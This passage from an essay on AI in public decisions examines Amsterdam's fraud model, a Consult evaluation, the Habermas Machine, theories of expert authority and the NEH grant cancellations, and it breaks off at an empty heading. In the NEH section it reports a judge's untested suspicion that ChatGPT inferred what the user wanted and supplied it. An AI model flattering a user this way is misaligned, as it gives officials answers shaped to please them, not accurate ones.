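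In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also referred more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but those investigations were hardly more likely to find anything.

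Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced their screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it against, whereas Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications. The plan published in the Dutch government's algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, was for an employee to check each of the model's labels. This makes any verdict on the model's accuracy doubtful. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not show that the system did not discriminate. The elected councillors agreed the following April. The city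 estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### How much the Participation Council could change

The benefit recipients had warned that the model would discriminate through variables such as age, which the city then removed. The pilot showed a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals, so the result does not show that the recipients understood the model better than Deloitte did. Their argument about proportionality is stronger because it did not depend on predicting how the model would behave. If 97 per cent of applicants are honest, someone has to justify scoring all of them, however well the scoring works and however carefully the data is handled.

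Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefits system. He may be right, but timing was part of the reason. When the city asked them about a fraud detector, they could influence which variables it used but apparently not whether the city needed one. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and also opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city could have considered that at the first stage, but by 2021 it was too late.

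The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant, and benefit recipients might have had more to contribute to that decision than data scientists. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 per cent of the Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it depends on what a needless investigation is like, and people who have been through one know that best.

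Even so, the Participation Council only advised, and elected politicians may overrule advisers if they answer their arguments. Stopping also had a drawback, because applications went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system also discriminated.

The Participation Council no longer existed by the time the elected councillors took their final vote. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the municipal decision that abolished it, cites an evaluation which found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent claimants.

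### An experiment in which everyone lost

Taking part late, without changing the outcome, might still make a loss easier to accept. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how two AI tools affect losers' consent, which is when people who didn't get the outcome they wanted still accept the decision as fair. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

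The first tool was an AI interviewer, which interviewed participants aloud for 45 minutes about their lives, work and opinions, a week before the vote. The second tool showed the interviewees as a crowd of avatars. A language model had predicted each person's support for the proposal from their interview, with 82 per cent accuracy on average, and avatars with higher predicted support stood further to the right. Participants had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium and high support, and could play recordings of those interviewees describing relevant experiences. They listened for about six minutes on average.

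The design was 2×2, meaning that it combined the presence or absence of each tool. Of the participants, 42 had both tools, 48 only the interview, 44 only the visualisation and 47 neither. Everyone then saw a page announcing that the decision had gone against them. Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × interview + β₂ × visualisation + β₃ × (interview × visualisation) + controls

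Y is a participant's score on an outcome such as trust, in standard deviations. "Interview" and "visualisation" are each 1 for people who had that tool and 0 for everyone else, so β₁ is the effect of the interview alone and β₂ is the effect of the visualisation alone. The controls include age, politics and initial opinions.

| Outcome | Visualisation alone (β₂) | Interview alone (β₁) |
|---|---|---|
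| Understanding how decisions were reached | +0.77 | Not significant |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | Not significant |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 (p = .06) | Not significant |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (p = .06) | +0.51 |
| Feeling that one had learned about the topic | +0.93 | +0.47 |

The visualisation raised perceived legitimacy. Its effects on understanding and trust were large, while those on compliance and feeling heard fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). People who saw it also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were not significantly more curious about other participants or more willing to engage with them. Some said their opinions had shifted, but their measured support for the proposals did not change significantly.

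The visualisation had much less effect on people who had given an interview. For them, its effect is β₂ + β₃, which for trust is 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and took the loss harder. If so, inviting people to speak at length may not help win their consent. But the interviewees had come back for a second session, while the others were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

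Participants had no influence on the result, because the researchers had arranged for everyone to lose. To make this believable, they selected the profiles on display so that average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant wondered whether the percentages "were not real", then heard their own recording and concluded that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the researchers had created the majority by choosing which profiles to show. This was a reasonable way to study losing. It also means that hearing real voices raised people's trust in a result that no vote had produced, and a council with something to hide could use the same method.

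It is uncertain how far the results would carry over to the buses. These were crowd-workers earning $10 an hour, facing simulated decisions, and none of them would lose a bus or a wage. People without the visualisation saw almost nothing but the outcome, so a plain table of votes with a paragraph of reasons might have achieved much of the same effect. One man or woman who had both tools still objected to the explanation that a majority had supported the proposal: "That's not a reason." (Other experiments on acceptance come later.)

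### Consult and the missing theme

A council that consults everybody may get more replies than it can read. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials can amend the list, and a language model then labels every response with the themes it contains.

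Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report the team's own test of the tool on a live consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials went through Consult's labels and corrected them. The measure of agreement was the F1 score:

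F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

If Consult finds cost and safety in a response, and the official adds night shifts, the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and officials left the labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and agreed exactly 62 per cent of the time, so Consult seems to agree with a person nearly as well as another person does. The comparison may overstate Consult's agreement, though, because the officials saw its labels before deciding and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

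Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors matter little, because policy depends mostly on which themes are most common, and the rankings barely changed. This is broadly true of their results, but the officials' corrections swapped the first and second themes in their example question. In two other questions, one theme moved five places.

The tool did worst at identifying reasons that its list of themes didn't cover. Officials used the label for these, "Other", 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where an official added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some officials used "Other" carelessly or for replies that were merely negative, so not every case was an idea that Consult had missed. Still, if the themes for the bus consultation are fares, punctuality and safety, the passenger's reply proposing parking charges might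 go into the statistics as an objection without a reason.

The officials later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list and had disappeared when the tool condensed it. Keeping the longer list would partly fix this, and so would showing it to some of the people who replied, since in Scotland only officials reviewed it.

Lazar and Manuali predicted this kind of trouble in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024). They accept that good summaries would help democracy by letting governments pay attention to far more people. But they cite research in which language models summarised common points well and missed rare, important ones, and they worry about a minority whom a policy would seriously harm. Much of that research is on models that newer ones have replaced. Their other reason still applies to newer models, because a ranking by frequency will put forty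 stranded passengers near the bottom even if it counts them perfectly.

### Group statements and the Habermas Machine

Other systems write new statements on a group's behalf. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The system drafts several statements that the group might share, predicts how each member would rank them, and returns the one with the most predicted support. The members criticise it and the system revises it. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to move towards a shared view. The researchers replicated the findings with a representative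 sample of the British public.

In *Generative Social Choice*, a related project by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 writes a short list of statements to represent a population. Lazar and Manuali report that 84 per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. They take the other 16 per cent to have seen a significant divergence between the statement and their view, which is a little unfair, since some of those people may have thought the statement merely good.

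The critics' main objections are stronger. A statement may win wide support by being vague enough to hide a disagreement. Everyone in town could endorse "a bus service that is affordable and meets people's needs", including the councillors who want to cut route 14. Participants in experiments also have little at stake and good reason to be agreeable. And if the system's statement settles the matter, the losing side can't check how the system got from their opinions to the result, whereas they could count a show of hands.

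Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics suffers from a shortage of options, because open debate usually produces enough of them. That is plausible for abortion or taxation, where hundreds of people propose policies for a living, but less so for a bus timetable, where one official using a chatbot may be the only person to consider the options before the vote. For a council, the best use of such a system is therefore probably at the start, to help residents draft goals and options, with the disagreements listed alongside. The council would have to consider these drafts, but nobody would have to accept them.

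### Models in place of citizens

Once a system can predict how people would rank a statement, leaders could easily consult the predictions instead of the people. Researchers have used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that each model might stand in for a voter. Several of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, including Tessler and Bakker, published work in 2025 on language models as "digital representatives" in group decisions.

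Lazar and Manuali do not dismiss the idea. Politicians often represent their voters badly, and a model could in principle follow one person's views more faithfully, with less effort on that person's part. They even think the experiment worth running. Their objection is that a good prediction would still leave out much of what participation is for:

- People form preferences partly by arguing with others, and a model trained on last month's survey keeps them as they were.
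- Meeting an opponent can make both sides readier to compromise, and two models that exchange text do nothing for the people they represent.
- New proposals often come from people with a stake in the problem, and models that extrapolate from existing opinions may not produce them.
- Someone still has to combine the models' votes, and the losers need a reason to accept how it was done.

Another difficulty is that participation authorises people to act. Even if a model correctly predicts that the passenger would accept losing route 14 in exchange for a cheaper taxi at night, she has not accepted it. The council needs her answer because it is her choice whether to accept, refuse or ask for more.

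The reply based on scale and cost is that few people can take part directly. Fulay and colleagues point out that in-person citizens' assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most decisions therefore get no assembly, and a night-shift worker with two children may be unable to attend the ones that take place. If the realistic alternative is that nobody speaks for her, even a rough prediction of her views might be an improvement.

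This is a serious argument, but most of it supports using AI to reach real people. The AI interviewer held more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes in two days, and Consult is meant to let governments handle far more replies than their staff could read unaided. Both are cheap compared with an assembly, and in both, real people say things they can later hold the council to. Simulation saves the additional cost of asking them, which is tiny for a bus route with nine evening passengers, or even forty.

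Neither side need object to a modest use of simulated participants before the consultation opens. The official could ask a chatbot what a night-shift nurse, a motorist and a shopkeeper might say about the four cuts. If the imaginary shopkeeper complains about parking charges, the official may realise that they belong on the list. She would then have a better list to put to the real nurse, who may want something the chatbot did not mention, such as a bus that leaves twenty minutes after the shift ends.

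## What counts as demonstrated expertise

The official can find out how well the chatbot imitates a night-shift nurse only by comparing its answers with what real nurses say. Demonstrated expertise depends on a record of such comparisons from several consultations, which other people can use to check whether the imitation deserves any weight.

People usually judge a human adviser's expertise by the adviser's track record. When the advice comes from an AI system, they should also consider the track record of whoever uses it. Even an excellent system makes mistakes, and if officials can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the council will adopt the mistakes too.

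### Testing the system and testing its users

The most direct way to test a system is local validation, which means trying it on cases from the place that will use it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a system at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers measured how often it gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. Epic, the American hospital software company that sold the system, had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent. The system missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

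A council could do something similar with its past timetable changes, by hiding what happened and asking the system to predict passenger numbers. However, a language model may have read about the results during its training. Recorded forecasts avoid this problem, because nobody has yet written about what will happen next year. The forecaster states a probability in advance, and someone scores it afterwards, often with the Brier score:

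Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the chatbot gives a 90 per cent chance that most of route 14's passengers will switch to another bus, and the transport officer gives 60 per cent. If they switch, the chatbot scores 0.01 and the officer 0.16. If they don't, the chatbot scores 0.81 and the officer 0.36. One forecast proves little, but fifty would give the council a fair idea of whose predictions to trust and whether the chatbot's confidence is justified.

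Some proposals can't be judged by a clear outcome. If the council cuts route 14, nobody will learn how the other three cuts would have turned out. The council can then use domain review, in which specialists mark the proposals for errors and omissions, preferably without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote each one. This is weaker evidence than an outcome because it measures agreement with specialists, who may all overlook the same thing. For example, transport planners who never think about parking charges will not notice that the list lacks them.

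Testing the users requires giving officials a batch of proposals, some with planted errors, and counting how many bad proposals they reject and how many good ones they accept. Both counts matter, since an official who rejects everything catches every error. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment was roughly a test of this kind. Good results for the system do not guarantee good results for its users, as Buijsman's recruiter example showed.

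A general benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models, can't replace any of these tests. Most of its questions are complete and have agreed answers, whereas the official's list depends on what she thought to ask. An average over many subjects can hide a weakness in the only one she cares about. If the questions are public, the model may have seen them in training. The score also measures only the model, so it is no evidence about the officials. Officials can still use a benchmark to decide which models to put through a proper trial, much as an employer uses degrees to screen applicants.

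### The argument from accuracy

Suppose a system passes every test. Someone might then argue that it should make the decisions itself:

1. The system judges this kind of question better than the leader does.
2. Following the better judge gives better results.
3. Whoever gives better results may decide.
4. So the system may decide.

A milder version would leave the leader in office but oblige her to do whatever the system advised.

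Imagine a mayor who must say which of her town's 100 bridges need repairs before winter. Engineers later open up every bridge and establish the truth. An AI system that gives no reasons turns out to have been wrong about 5 bridges, and the mayor about 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, the results would look like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor right | 76 | 4 |
| Mayor wrong | 19 | 1 |

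They disagree about 23 bridges, and the system is right about 19 of those. If the mayor always follows it, she makes 5 mistakes instead of 20. She could do better still by overruling it only where it is wrong:

Mistakes = 5 − correct overrulings + mistaken overrulings

If she corrects three of the system's mistakes and wrongly overrules it twice, the total falls to 4. If she corrects all four but wrongly overrules it six times, the total rises to 7. Overruling therefore helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Since she is right in just 4 of the 23 disagreements, she needs more than a hunch, such as an inspector's report or a reason from the system that she can check.

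So the mayor should normally follow the system about bridges even though it doesn't explain its judgments. But a count of mistakes leaves out how bad they are. If the system's five mistakes are dangerous bridges it passed as safe, and the mayor's twenty are sound bridges she would have closed for a week, her record is better. The premise that following the better judge gives better results is true only if "better" accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the town has to decide how to weigh those harms.

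### Why being right does not put anyone in charge

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that whoever gets better results may decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to an expert who claims the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. But he holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. University graduates, for example, may know more about politics but also share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. A voter can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it. Similarly, a bus passenger might suspect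 that a chatbot learned about transport mainly from people who drive.

The bridge system is less open to this kind of doubt because engineers have checked its record and anyone can look it up. That is a good reason to consult the system and to criticise a mayor who ignores it, but it doesn't put the system in charge. Even the engineers who opened up the bridges, and who know more about them than the mayor or the system, can't close a road until the town gives them the power.

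Competence matters in Estlund's own theory. He describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has to obey, although he never agreed to, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. Estlund also defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance; otherwise, tossing a coin would be just as fair. His objection therefore allows competence to be one of several conditions of legitimacy.

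Accuracy may give dissenters a reason to accept a decision, whereas Rawls and Waldron doubted that total benefit could. Suppose every bus route has a 20 per cent chance of being cut by mistake if the councillors decide, and a 5 per cent chance if they follow the system. Before anyone knows which routes will be cut, every passenger has a reason to prefer the system, including the one who later loses her bus.

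This reply fails if the system's mistakes keep harming the same people. It also fails if the passenger's loss was not a mistake. If the council's goal is the lowest cost per journey, a perfect system might choose route 14 for the cut every time. The passenger disagrees with that goal, so the system's low error rate gives her no reason to accept the cut.

### When it makes sense to defer

Raz links competence to authority differently. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he judges an authority by whether following it helps people to act on their own reasons, so good results overall are not enough. Authority therefore varies from person to person and from subject to subject. In Raz's example, an expert on drugs may not be bound by the government's rulings on drug safety, although most other people are.

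The mayor wants to keep people safe on bridges, and she does this better by following the system, so she has good reason to defer. Raz adds that deferring means letting the authority's judgement replace one's own instead of weighing the two together. The figures for the bridges show that if the mayor treats the system's answer as one consideration among many and then follows her own view, she brings back the mistakes she was trying to avoid.

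Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum, but a total that is out by thousands may look normal. So the mayor can defer to the system in general and still refuse to sign a report that recommends repairs to a bridge the town demolished last year. This suggests a realistic standard for people who use AI proposals, which is that they know enough to recognise clear mistakes and have tests or specialists to find the others.

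The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz explains why it can be wise to do as someone says, but not why that person may demand it. If I ignore a good financial adviser, I may be foolish, but I have not disobeyed her. The objection seems right about the mayor and the bridge system, because the system makes no demands on anyone. But residents have to obey the mayor when she closes a bridge, whatever they think of the advice behind it, because her power to close it comes from her office.

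Raz himself limits the argument in a later essay. He says that on some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most people would say that choosing a husband or wife is one of these matters. It is less clear how much of a town's politics qualifies, but choosing the town's goals plausibly does.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that accurate systems could threaten legitimacy even if people had good reasons to follow them in each individual decision. He models his argument about "algocracy", his word for rule by algorithm, on Estlund's worry about rule by experts. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder.

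Suppose the mayor follows the bridge system's advice for ten years and then retires. Her successor has never had to judge a bridge, so he is unlikely to notice the system's mistakes. Residents who once argued with the mayor about a closure now hear only that the system recommended it. The town has lost its ability to question the result, even though every decision to defer was sensible.

Danaher reaches a rather pessimistic conclusion about such systems. He finds that resisting them would mean giving up real benefits, and he doubts that ways of living with them, such as better human review or giving people AI assistants of their own, would be enough.

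Danaher may be too pessimistic about bridges. Few people understand how their water company tests for bacteria, but that doesn't obviously make the tests illegitimate. Citizens can also take part by deciding which powers to delegate and by taking them back, as Stone and Mittelstadt suggest with their example of licensed insurers. Danaher's worry is more serious if the habit of deferring spreads from judging which bridges are weak to deciding which parts of town should have them.

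### Which goal to pursue

If the mayor asks the system whether the town should spend its money on bridges or buses, the claim that the system is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100 no longer has a clear meaning, because the engineers can't find the right answer by inspecting anything. Someone could compare the system's answers with those of a panel of philosophers, with a survey of residents, or with what residents think ten years later. Each comparison measures agreement with somebody, and people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whom to compare the system with.

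Some goals are still better than others. A system can point out that two of the council's aims conflict, or that nobody has considered the hospital. It can produce an argument that changes the mayor's mind. But she has to judge the argument itself, because she can't rely on the system's record as she did with the bridges. Even if somebody discovered the correct answers to questions about goals, Estlund's objection would still apply.

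Questions that seem factual often depend on goals. Whether a bridge needs repairs depends on engineering, but also on how much risk the town will accept and what else it could do with the money. The engineers who marked a system's answers to such questions right or wrong must have used some threshold for a safe bridge. So before a leader defers to the system's record, she should ask who chose the standard used to grade it.

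### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after officials used ChatGPT to help select them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, reconstructed how this happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives and museum projects. Its normal procedure for awarding them includes expert judgement. Panels of outside reviewers assess the applications and staff make recommendations. A council of private citizens, whom the president selects for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them, then advises the agency's chair. With narrow exceptions, the chair must wait for the council's advice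 but does not have to take it. Chairs have taken it more than 90 per cent of the time. Estlund could hardly object to this arrangement, in which experts advise and the authority belongs to an official whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated existing grants by how closely they related to these subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had any experience in government, administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot",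 and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel, particularly among those the agency's staff had rated as not applicable. He entered each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with "Yes" or "No" and give a brief explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

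| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create an inclusive experience |
| Saving recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It would share valuable cultural heritage |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It would celebrate historic architecture and culture |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It would improve students' well-being |

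The wording of the question probably explains some of these answers. "Relate at all" is so broad that the word "inclusive" in a museum's description may be enough for a "Yes". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it, which would be sycophancy. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a project with veterans and others in West Texas, giving as its reason that the project focused on veterans.

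Nobody could have measured ChatGPT's accuracy at this task, because without a definition of DEI there were no right answers to compare its answers with. But the agency's staff had also rated the grants, so a rough check was possible by reading the applications on which their ratings and ChatGPT's differed. Fox looked for such disagreements, but he used them to add grants to the list. The government could not identify any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that he was not exercising judgement, though it is not a controlled test.

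#### The acting chair

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, could recognise at least some of the bad answers, although nobody had told him that they came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When lawyers later showed him more examples, he said that ChatGPT had mischaracterised a project to digitise old books with movable flaps.

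McDonald did not oppose the whole exercise. He testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible after the Biden administration. He also claimed to have made the final decision, but he could not explain why a project on Virginia in the revolutionary era had survived when others had not. McMahon concluded that a "decisionmaker" who can't explain such choices has no meaningful authority over them. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and sent them from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. A letter that McMahon reproduces refers to the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but does not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum that received it could not have known that it needed to dispute the word "inclusive".

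#### The government's defence

The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented citations in a brief. The same reasoning would apply to a council that blamed a chatbot for its list of bus cuts.

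The government also argued that an elected administration may set new goals, reward merit and reduce waste. This argument is better, because if nobody's expertise settles which goals to pursue, elected leaders do not need a background in the humanities to change what the government pays for. McMahon accepted that these aims might well be legitimate in the abstract. But Congress is elected too, and it had told the NEH to support work on the country's diverse heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE also had not compared the merit of any grants, and whether a project's description mentions women or Black people does not show its merit or whether it is wasteful.

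#### The ruling

On 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for their apparent views and their association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as criteria. DOGE also had no statutory authority to choose which grants to end. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August.

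None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT's mistakes or on the inexperience of the people using it. McMahon held that it did not matter whether a grant's DEI label was correct, because the government had cancelled the grant for having the label. The government would still have violated the First Amendment if a panel of professors had applied a precise definition of DEI without error and it had cancelled the same grants for the same reason. The agency's own staff, who knew the field, had begun the sorting. Expertise also could not have given DOGE a power that Congress had given to the chair. The ruling on DOGE's authority is close to a legal version of Estlund's question.

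The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", which in American law means that an agency failed to consider the evidence or to reason sensibly from it. McMahon did not decide that claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it uncertain whether her court could hear such claims about grants. A ruling might have addressed more fully the use of an untested system by untrained staff.

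The case is therefore more useful here for its facts than for its holdings, which neither ban AI in government nor require agencies to use experts. An agency with an established system of expert review lost control of the decision to people who had no way of recognising a bad answer. The acting chair recognised several bad answers but could not stop those people. The case is extreme, and most officials presumably read more than a spreadsheet before consulting a chatbot. But the prompt became known only because the court ordered the government to hand over its records, so it is hard to know how unusual the rest of the method was.

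### Directors who rely on experts

A company board that closes a warehouse on an AI system's advice might hope that a rule about experts will protect it. Under section 141(e) of the corporation law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on certain kinds of advice. The advice can come from an outsider if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the company selected the person with reasonable care.

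AI output fits this rule poorly. The rule refers to a "person", which in Delaware's statutes ordinarily covers individuals and organisations, and a chatbot is neither. The company that built the chatbot is an organisation, but it did not study the warehouse or offer an opinion about it. Professional competence is also hard to establish. A board can ask where an engineer trained, what she has worked on and whether she has closed a warehouse before, but it may have only a general benchmark score for a chatbot. Reasonable care in selecting an adviser should also mean more than using whichever chatbot the company already pays for.

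A chatbot also lacks the accountability that makes it sensible to protect reliance on human experts. Even with human experts, the protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The finance director had calculated whether a buyer could finance the purchase from the company's own cash flow, but had not tried to work out what the company was worth. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", so the directors could not use either man's remarks as a defence.

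A board could make the same mistake with an AI system. If a manager asks the system which warehouse would be cheapest to close, the answer may be accurate without being evidence that the company should close one.

Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely on reports from the company's own officers and employees, and the wording about expert competence does not clearly apply to them. AI output can therefore come under the rule more easily if, for example, an operations manager includes a chatbot's analysis in her report and the board relies on it. This is reasonable if she has checked the analysis and can defend it, because the board can then question her. If she has only copied it, the board is relying on the chatbot, and directors who knew this would find it harder to claim good faith.

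The rule mainly protects directors from paying for their mistakes when shareholders sue. The warehouse workers usually cannot bring such a claim. Even if a court accepted the chatbot as an expert, the workers would learn only that the directors were safe from liability, which gives them no reason to accept the closure.

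## Who benefits and who is harmed

An operations manager can check every figure in a chatbot's analysis, find no mistakes, and still give the board a proposal that warehouse workers have good grounds to contest. The analysis may identify the cheapest warehouse to close by counting rent, wages and delivery times, but leave out the months that workers will spend looking for other jobs. Which proposal is best depends on choices about what to count, whose interests to include and how to trade them off. When nobody makes these choices deliberately, the wording of the prompt or the system's defaults determine them.

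### A timetable for a thousand passengers

Suppose the council asks an AI system for the bus timetable that saves passengers the most time. The system proposes one that shortens the daily journeys of 900 people by 10 minutes each and lengthens those of the other 100 by 45 minutes each.

Total gain = 900 × 10 − 100 × 45 = 9,000 − 4,500 = 4,500 minutes

The mean gain is 4.5 minutes per person, although no passenger gains 4.5 minutes. In the sum, ten more minutes in bed for several people also offsets a nurse's loss of 45 minutes, which may make her late for her shift.

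Many people think that a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, because passengers have arranged jobs and childcare around the buses they already have. Let each lost minute count w times as much as a gained one:

Weighted gain = 9,000 − 4,500w

The proposal still comes out ahead by 2,250 if w is 1.5, breaks even if w is 2, and falls short by 4,500 if w is 3. So it fails whenever losses count more than twice as much as gains. The council can't find the right value of w by collecting better data on journeys.

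A heavy weight on losses has the awkward side effect of protecting whatever arrangement already exists. Suppose the new timetable is running and someone proposes going back to the old one. Now 100 people would gain 45 minutes and 900 would lose 10, so with w at 3 the result is 4,500 − 27,000 = −22,500. By this measure, the council should keep whichever timetable it already has. This helps people who planned their lives around that timetable but is hard on people it never served well.

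### When the losers are already worst off

Suppose the 100 are hospital night staff with long journeys and low pay. The council might decide to count their minutes three times as much as other people's, whether they gain or lose them. The new timetable then scores 9,000 − 13,500 = −4,500, and going back from it scores +4,500. The old timetable comes out better from either starting point, whereas with a weight on losses the result depends on which timetable is already in place. Weighting the minutes this way reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it.

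If the 100 are instead well-paid commuters who have cars at home, the same view supports the new timetable. But the council has to say in what respect people are worst off. A surgeon may have the longest journey in town, and a system given only journey times would rank her as the most disadvantaged passenger.

Compensation may also change the answer. Suppose each of the 900 would pay £1 a day for the ten minutes, and each of the 100 would accept £6 a day for the longer journey. The council could add 70p to the winners' daily fares, raise £630, pay the losers £600 and leave everyone better off. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. That is a reasonable test of efficiency, but a nurse who never receives the £6 has as much to complain about as before. Poor people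 may also accept less money for the same loss because they need the money more, so a plan that puts its losses on them looks cheap.

Some losses are hard to make up for with money. If the nurse would otherwise lose her job, she needs a taxi to the hospital more than £6. The council could also ask the system for a timetable that doesn't make anyone lose more than 15 minutes. If the total gain then falls from 4,500 minutes to 3,000, councillors can openly debate whether the limit is worth giving up 1,500 minutes.

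### Boston's school start times

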